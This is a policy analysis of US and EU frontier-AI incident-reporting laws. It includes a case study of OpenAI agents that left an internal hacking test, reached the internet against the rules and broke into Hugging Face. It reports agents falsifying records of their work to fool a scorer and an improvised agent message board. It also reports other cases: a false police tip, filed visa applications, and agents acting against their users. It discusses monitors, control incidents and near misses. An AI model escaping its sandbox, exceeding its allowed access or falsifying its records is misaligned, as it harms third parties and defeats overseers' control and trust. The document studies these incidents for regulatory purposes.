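California's legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, assess it before release, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts to advise on alternatives. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the second bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

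| Part of the test | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those with revenue over $500 million |
| On what and when | Models before training, before release and afterwards; incidents that raised the risk of critical harm | Models at release and in internal use; incidents, mostly after someone is hurt |
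| What they must do | Write a safety protocol, keep a shutdown capability, assess models, hire an auditor, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each model, report incidents |
| Who receives the result, by when | The Attorney General, within 72 hours for incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days for incidents |
| Who checks, with what consequence | An outside auditor and the Attorney General; up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, or 30 per cent for repeat offences | The Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |

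For a model whose training computation cost $200 million, the largest penalty under SB 1047 would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat. Those penalties would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, whereas a developer can owe a penalty under SB 53 for failing to file a document.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". But SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and then limits most of its duties to companies with high revenue. Newsom's experts had advised against thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. So the reason Newsom gave for the veto doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53's lower cost to developers probably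 explains more, although Newsom had also asked for a law based on better evidence, and SB 53 was meant to produce some.

Organised opposition also shrank between the two bills. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists five opponents and four groups that would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Legislators had weakened the bill partly to satisfy its opponents, so although weak opposition seems to predict success here, it was also a result of bargaining. Anyone who counted opponents only on the day of the final vote would mistake it for the cause of the bill's success.

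Existing practice is a better candidate explanation for SB 53, since it came first. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks, which the statute's findings describe as an industry best practice that not every company follows consistently. Senator Scott Wiener's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it would formalise practices Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed and stop competition from eroding them.

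### What California counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident, each narrowly.

The first kind is accessing, changing or copying a model's weights without permission, if this "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a criminal copies a model's weights in March and uses the copy to hurt somebody in November. The developer may know about the theft within a day, but it doesn't become a critical safety incident until the injury eight months later. Even then, the developer would have to learn that the injury involved the stolen copy.

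The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. An unsupervised cyberattack that caused $900 million in property damage and no injuries appears not to qualify.

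The third kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." The statute doesn't define loss of control, so people could argue about whether it covers an AI agent that ignored its instructions, but only after somebody had been hurt.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that clearly requires no injury or damage. The model must deceive the frontier developer, not a customer, for the purpose of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

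Wiener's press release makes the reporting requirement sound broader than it is in the text. Its examples of reportable incidents include "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of control, but it doesn't mention that a threat alone isn't reportable or that somebody must be hurt. These limits matter in practice. LawAI, a legal research group, says state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

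A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. The report includes the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The office must review these reports and may also review reports from the public. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

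As in the EU, the 15 days start only when the developer knows of an incident, so a developer that looks less carefully has less to report. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they approach "identifying and responding to" critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum for how thoroughly they must look.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but the $1 million penalty applies only to "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold and hid a fatal incident would break the law without facing that penalty. For large developers, the reporting duty passes the five-part test, though weakly on the last part, because the Attorney General can go to court but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company.

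### Who asked for the changes

Legislators added many of these limits to SB 53 during its last weeks in the legislature. According to the committee, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Earlier draft (2025) | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
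| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Changes to which developers are covered | By the Attorney General | By the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Protected whistleblowers | Included contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
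| Casualties that make a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change, to the requirement to report stolen weights, made the law broader. It came on 5 September 2025, about a week before the final votes. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters even before anyone is hurt because whoever fully controls a model can train its safeguards away.

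It is harder to establish who asked for each change. Wiener's spokesman said the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association. But Wiener couldn't recall many details, and staff declined to say who had proposed particular edits. When the San Francisco Public Press later requested legislative records, it received letters organisations had sent to committees, but none of Wiener's direct correspondence.

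The best evidence concerns whistleblowers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another sponsor of the bill, said that companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal trade secrets or harm the companies' reputations. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so the Public Press overstates the law's limits when it lists these employees as unprotected before harm occurs.

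After the September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still wanted changes, according to a letter in the committee's analysis. They asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexibility in the 15-day deadline, and no need to justify redactions. Industry clearly influenced the bill, but the groups got none of these changes.

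SB 53 also has two inconsistent definitions of "critical safety incident", one for reporting and one for whistleblowers. Only the whistleblower definition covers access to model weights that results in property damage, so the same theft can be a critical safety incident for whistleblowers but not for reporting.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including those that had only increased the risk of serious harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, OpenAI and a political fund with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied to align it with California's law. The San Francisco Public Press cites a report that Hochul's office sent legislators a draft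 that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with language almost identical to SB 53.

New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it through a second bill. KPMG (2026) says the amendments to the RAISE Act were designed to match many of California's provisions. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, but the maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures. An audit requirement had also been dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

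Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Nearly the same definition | Nearly the same definition |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
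| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois probably went further because it could copy most of the text from two existing laws, much as the European Commission had copied from medical-device law. A developer that already had to publish a framework in California could reuse it in Illinois, and the audit was the main new expense. The shock of the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't explain the decision, because the bill went to the governor on 26 June, before the break-in (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

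Anthropic and OpenAI also stayed out of the technology industry's fierce lobbying against the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three laws as the basis of a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A company that expects regulation may prefer three similar laws to fifty different ones.

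All three state laws were enacted after Trump returned to office, and they have so far survived his administration's opposition. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the US Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that several states, including Colorado and Texas, narrowed or withdrew legislation, but that the order did not stop the three frontier laws. A president can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

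### Trust but verify

The phrase "trust but verify" entered this debate through *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's experts published in June 2025. The reasoning is that developers know most about their models, while a government that writes detailed rules too early may require the wrong precautions and one that waits may act too late. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as an attempt to resolve this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and government bodies check the claims. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, also co-led Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports.

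John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Comparing the three state laws, Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The main objection to SB 53 is that it lets developers decide what their duties contain. A large developer must publish how it "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessments and security, and then comply with what it wrote, but the law sets no standard for any of them. Suppose one company promises weekly reviews of its most capable model by outsiders, and another promises reviews "as appropriate". If each holds one review a year, the first could owe $1 million and the second nothing, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first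 company to promise less.

SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose themselves. They can redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted versions, but SB 53 does not.

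Having to publish a framework does constrain a developer somewhat. A large developer that materially weakens its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so competitors, journalists and employees can see what it dropped. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. Before SB 53, a company had no legal duty to explain why it abandoned a voluntary promise. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities law, which requires a company to disclose its risks and leaves the public to decide what to do about them. The comparison is less reassuring for people who never use a model but could be harmed by it, because they can't opt out of a cyberattack on their city the way an investor can refuse to buy a risky share.

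The Illinois audits add the verification that California dropped, but they check a company against its own standards. An audit could show that the second company had kept its vague promise. Incident reports have a similar weakness. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require these reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

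California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require the same review for the definition of a critical safety incident.

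## How reporting duties worked when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay on isolated computers. Instead, hundreds of AI agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for something that would help them pass the test. The break-in tested laws already in force in California and the European Union that required OpenAI to report serious incidents.

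These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board or what it meant, and testing resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected them, shut them out and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that the agents were its own.

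OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to this test. OpenAI later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act specifies which internal tests a developer must monitor.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt.

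The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is harder to judge. The law excludes tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the exclusion covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the agents had also falsified parts of the record of what they had done in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, because they believed an automated scorer would check how they got their answers.

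A lawyer could argue from this that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, though the deception would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR published its finding sixteen days after Snow spoke. Snow's answer was defensible, but the case was less clear than it sounded at the hearing.

The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is reasonable for an ordinary hack, such as a criminal stealing an AI company's payroll records, because an office that watches for AI catastrophes has no particular need to know about it. In this case, though, OpenAI's own models carried out the break-in.

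Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If the thresholds lie above everything that has happened so far, the state will receive no reports until something worse happens, even though supporters defend the law as a way to gather evidence. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned the previous November that, with no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the break-in.

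Even if SB 53 had applied, the state would hardly have learned of the break-in any sooner. Counting from 20 July, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced the break-in. A reporting duty is more useful for incidents that a company doesn't announce. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, and SB 53 didn't cover it either. In a review published in May, METR reported another 44 cases in which internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The four companies gave METR the information voluntarily.

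### Whether the vetoed bill would have done better

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047". The bill's text mostly supports this. It would have required a report when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. An incident could do so, for example, because a model acted autonomously without a user's request or because controls critically failed. Both happened in July.

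Critical harm meant events such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The only decent argument open to OpenAI's lawyers would have been that a break-in at a dataset host revealed an existing risk of such harm and didn't increase it. But OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make that argument hard to maintain. Wiener is probably right, although he was running for Congress at the time and stood to benefit from being right.

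SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, also after OpenAI's announcement. The bill might have made more difference in May, because if the first unauthorised internet access had counted as a critical failure of controls, the state could have learned of it about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 53, defends the vetoed bill on other grounds, arguing that it would have led to mandatory audits and further measures against loss of control. It is unclear whether a yearly audit would have found that one type of test ran without monitors.

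### Why the European duty applied

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office under Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "and possible corrective measures to address them" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

It is less clear why the break-in was a serious incident. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined. But the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and that description fits the July events well. Counting from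 20 July, the report was due on 25 July.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. At least two limits in the Act could exclude a future incident. First, the Act requires actual harm, which would have been hard to identify if Hugging Face had blocked the agents at the first attempt. Second, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it had no duty to report the incident to the AI Office.

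The timing also mattered, because the AI Office's power to impose fines began only on 2 August, thirteen days after OpenAI made the connection.

### What federal law covered

American federal law had no equivalent. Merken and Scarcella's Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) describes several general laws that cover parts of the problem. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. All fifty states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety.

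These laws were written to protect investors, consumers and people whose data leaks. OpenAI said that the break-in did not affect its customers' data, so data-breach laws would mainly apply to Hugging Face, which lost information. A developer may have nothing to disclose under any of these laws if it sees alarming behaviour in a test but no data leaks and no investors or consumers are affected.

| Part of the test | California (SB 53) | EU (Article 55 and the code) | US federal law |
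|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Held: OpenAI is a large frontier developer | Held, though less clearly for an unreleased model | Failed: no general duty on AI developers |
| On what and when | Failed: no injury, and the state did not treat it as reportable deception | Held: a serious cybersecurity breach, on the code's wording | Failed |
| What they must do | Existed, but never applied: send a short report | Held: report the incident and possible remedies | Failed |
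| Who receives the result, by when | Existed, but never applied: emergency office, 15 days | Held: AI Office, five days under the code | Failed |
| Who checks, with what consequence | Weak: court action, but no inspections | Failed in July, held from 2 August | Failed, apart from general laws on fraud, data and consumers |

New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, and they define incidents almost as California's does. A shorter deadline like theirs would have made no difference in California, because the break-in never triggered a reporting deadline there.

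### The investigation OpenAI allowed

No law required an outside investigation, so OpenAI decided whether to have one and what it could cover. It invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 26 August the researchers published a 91-page analysis and OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

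The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to fix the problems were also out of scope. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. They could describe the terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't public.

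METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also extended the visit beyond the planned two days and handed over more than a thousand transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

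As a result, there is a detailed account of what the agents did but almost no outside account of what OpenAI's staff did. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder lists some of what it thinks these investigations should establish, including which safeguards were active at the time.

### What the shock produced

The break-in was a shocking event, which is one of the eight candidate features, and it got a fast response. Within four months of OpenAI's announcement, a company, a state government and several federal bodies had reacted.

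| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Who has to obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August | OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 | Request | Nobody |
| 9 September | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding law | Mainly organisations that audit AI |
| 18 September | Governor Newsom's order | Order to agencies | State agencies |
| 9 October | White House task force's demand for disclosure | Demand | Developers, if it has legal force |
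| Mid-October | Task force assigns an official to design a reporting process | Order to an official | The official |
| 16 October | Federal practices for incidents in training and testing | Voluntary guidance | Nobody |
| 18 November | California's proposals for stricter laws | Recommendation | Nobody |

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems, and that AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The two statutes make audits more credible, but California still doesn't require a frontier developer to have one. The break-in may have had little to do with either statute, since legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025.

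OpenAI asked for a requirement that came closer to addressing the problem. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" means that failed attempts would count, but the requirement is otherwise narrow. It wouldn't cover the agents' week inside OpenAI's own network, because OpenAI isn't a third party. It also wouldn't cover a later case at Anthropic, because the model involved bypassed no security controls and took no confidential information. That model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but it found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

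OpenAI also published its request late, ten days before the California legislature's 31 August deadline for passing bills. The timing explains the lack of a new reporting duty better than a lack of interest does, and legislators can take the question up again in 2027.

Newsom chose an executive order in the meantime, although he had vetoed tougher rules two years before (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the law and told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The group's recommendations go well beyond SB 53, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing from training onwards and widen incident reporting. It could also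 order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

These proposals would replace much of the discretion that SB 53 gives developers. Even Singer, Ziosi and others, who defended "trust but verify" in a Carnegie report a week earlier, wrote there that California needed to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the proposals depend on a new governor as well as the legislature.

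The White House used the strongest language. Its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said after the visa incident that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. No procedure for doing so existed at the time. A few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Merken and Scarcella had reported in September that no general federal law required such disclosure. A developer could reasonably want to stay on good terms with the White House, but the demand still lacked a recipient, a deadline in days and a penalty.

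A duty to report "immediately" also needs a starting point. In another case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, which was fairly prompt after noticing but more than two months after the tip. The police complained about the delay.

The newest federal document creates no new duty. On 2 November NIST published the findings of a workshop on incident management (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). More than 400 people attended the workshop in May, before the break-in. The list of future work includes clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users.

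### Control incidents and near misses

The October practices are not legally binding, but CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test models. They also contain definitions that a legislature could copy. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The definition includes incidents that affect no one outside the company, but an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it.

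California's definition depends mostly on how much harm resulted, while the federal one depends on what the agent did. The break-in at Hugging Face is plainly a control incident. The visa applications look like one too, as Hoefer observes, and so does the unauthorised internet access in May, if it was "significant". The agencies have put off setting a severity scale, so for now each company has to decide what "significant" means.

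The same document defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an agent found a working password for another company's server but a filter stopped it before it could log in, that would probably qualify. One of the ten practices is to notify the government, and Hoefer says the document provides channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

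Hoefer argues that near misses are worth collecting because they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. The July break-in fits this argument well because agents had been finding ways onto the internet for weeks before any of them reached Hugging Face.

Requiring a report each time an agent nearly got past a control could produce too many reports to be useful. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its test. If there were 20,000 and one in a hundred made such an attempt, the rule would produce 200 reports. An office with a few staff would learn little from them, and a developer with better monitors would look worse than one that wasn't watching, because it would report more attempts. A rule could instead require one report for each newly discovered weakness, with a count of how often agents had tried to exploit it.

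GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September by Zaheed Kara, puts near misses first among seven proposals. Each answers a problem that came up in the Hugging Face case:

| GovAI's proposal | Where the problem appeared |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Early warnings in May reached no regulator under SB 53 |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The break-in happened during an internal test |
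| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI chose the investigators' dates and subjects |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | The public did not learn whose agents they were until 21 July |
| Specify what data developers must keep | METR's datasets missed a small part of the activity, and agents had falsified some records |
| Try legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI's account of May could be used against it |
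| Make developers plan repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI's planned repairs were outside METR's investigation |

GovAI makes these proposals for the EU as well as the American states. The European duty worked in July, but it doesn't require an independent investigation or regular sharing of lessons with other developers.

### When a candid report becomes evidence

The sixth proposal responds to the most serious objection. Hoefer points out that a good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. OpenAI has published that a team saw disallowed internet access in late May, and anyone suing over the break-in would start with that fact. The next company to have a similar incident, with Bonta's investigation in mind, may write a shorter report or take longer to decide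 that it has "discovered" anything.

The European Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. A court could still draw its own conclusions from the facts in the report. The House bill on incident reporting would go further by keeping the report itself out of court, except in a case about the duty to report.

Such protection puts victims at a disadvantage. A company in Hugging Face's position can reconstruct what happened on its own servers, but only the developer knows which warnings it ignored. If the law protected those facts as well as the report, the victim might never prove negligence. If it protected only the report, a plaintiff could still demand the logs and question the engineers, so the developer's lawyers would still have a reason to keep the logs short. A protected report would therefore work better alongside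 GovAI's fifth proposal, a fixed list of the data that developers must keep.

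## Audits of whether written commitments and duties are carried out

California's reporting duty is less than a year old, so there has been little time to study companies' compliance. Researchers and government auditors have had longer to check three older sets of promises and duties: AI companies' promises to the White House, New York City's requirements for employers that use hiring software, and the US government's requirements for its own agencies. The figures are low for all three, but they measure different things.

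### Promises to the White House

Eight more companies joined the first seven in making voluntary commitments to the White House in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items in the White House's own words, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

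The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst, with four. The promises themselves varied even more than the companies:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
| Help people identify AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who find faults | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |
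| Share safety information with governments | 13% |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0% |

The 92 per cent average is inflated because half the companies made no sound or image models and automatically got full marks. The other half averaged 84 per cent. The 17 per cent comes from the paper's abstract. The main text gives 22.9 per cent, but the average can't exceed 21 per cent because eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds.

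The commitment to share safety information with governments comes closest to monitoring that specifies who receives the information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this commitment, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Wang and colleagues had to make many judgement calls because the promises were vague. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. They refused Salesforce a point for its rewards programme because the company didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems. Other researchers could reasonably have decided either case differently.

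A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. A company that sells a model has a good commercial reason to describe what it can do, whether or not it promised to. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

Nine of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Anyone can check whether and when each company published the safety framework it had promised by February 2025. It is much harder to check whether the companies monitor how close their models are to dangerous thresholds, because that work is internal. A tally of published frameworks would therefore measure only the part of their commitments that is easier to check.

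### A hiring law whose scope employers decide

New York City's Local Law 144 is binding and, as written, satisfies almost all of the five-part test. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

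The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their rate of advancement divided by the men's, or 0.4 divided by 0.5, which is 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

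For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each site. Only 18 employers had published an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not reflect the rest of the job market. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

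A more serious difficulty than these ordinary limits of a survey is that nobody outside a company knows whether the law applies to it. Under the department's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers use the same software. The law applies to the first, which gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and the CV and the interview 30 per cent each. A candidate would notice no difference at the second, but the law doesn't apply there because the interview gets 40 per cent, the score gets 30 per cent, and the score never overrules anyone.

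Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer without a visible audit might not use any covered software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its software isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have put the audit on an obscure page, notified candidates by email, or paid for an audit and kept the result private. Only some of these are violations. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a search can find employers that comply but can't show that the rest don't.

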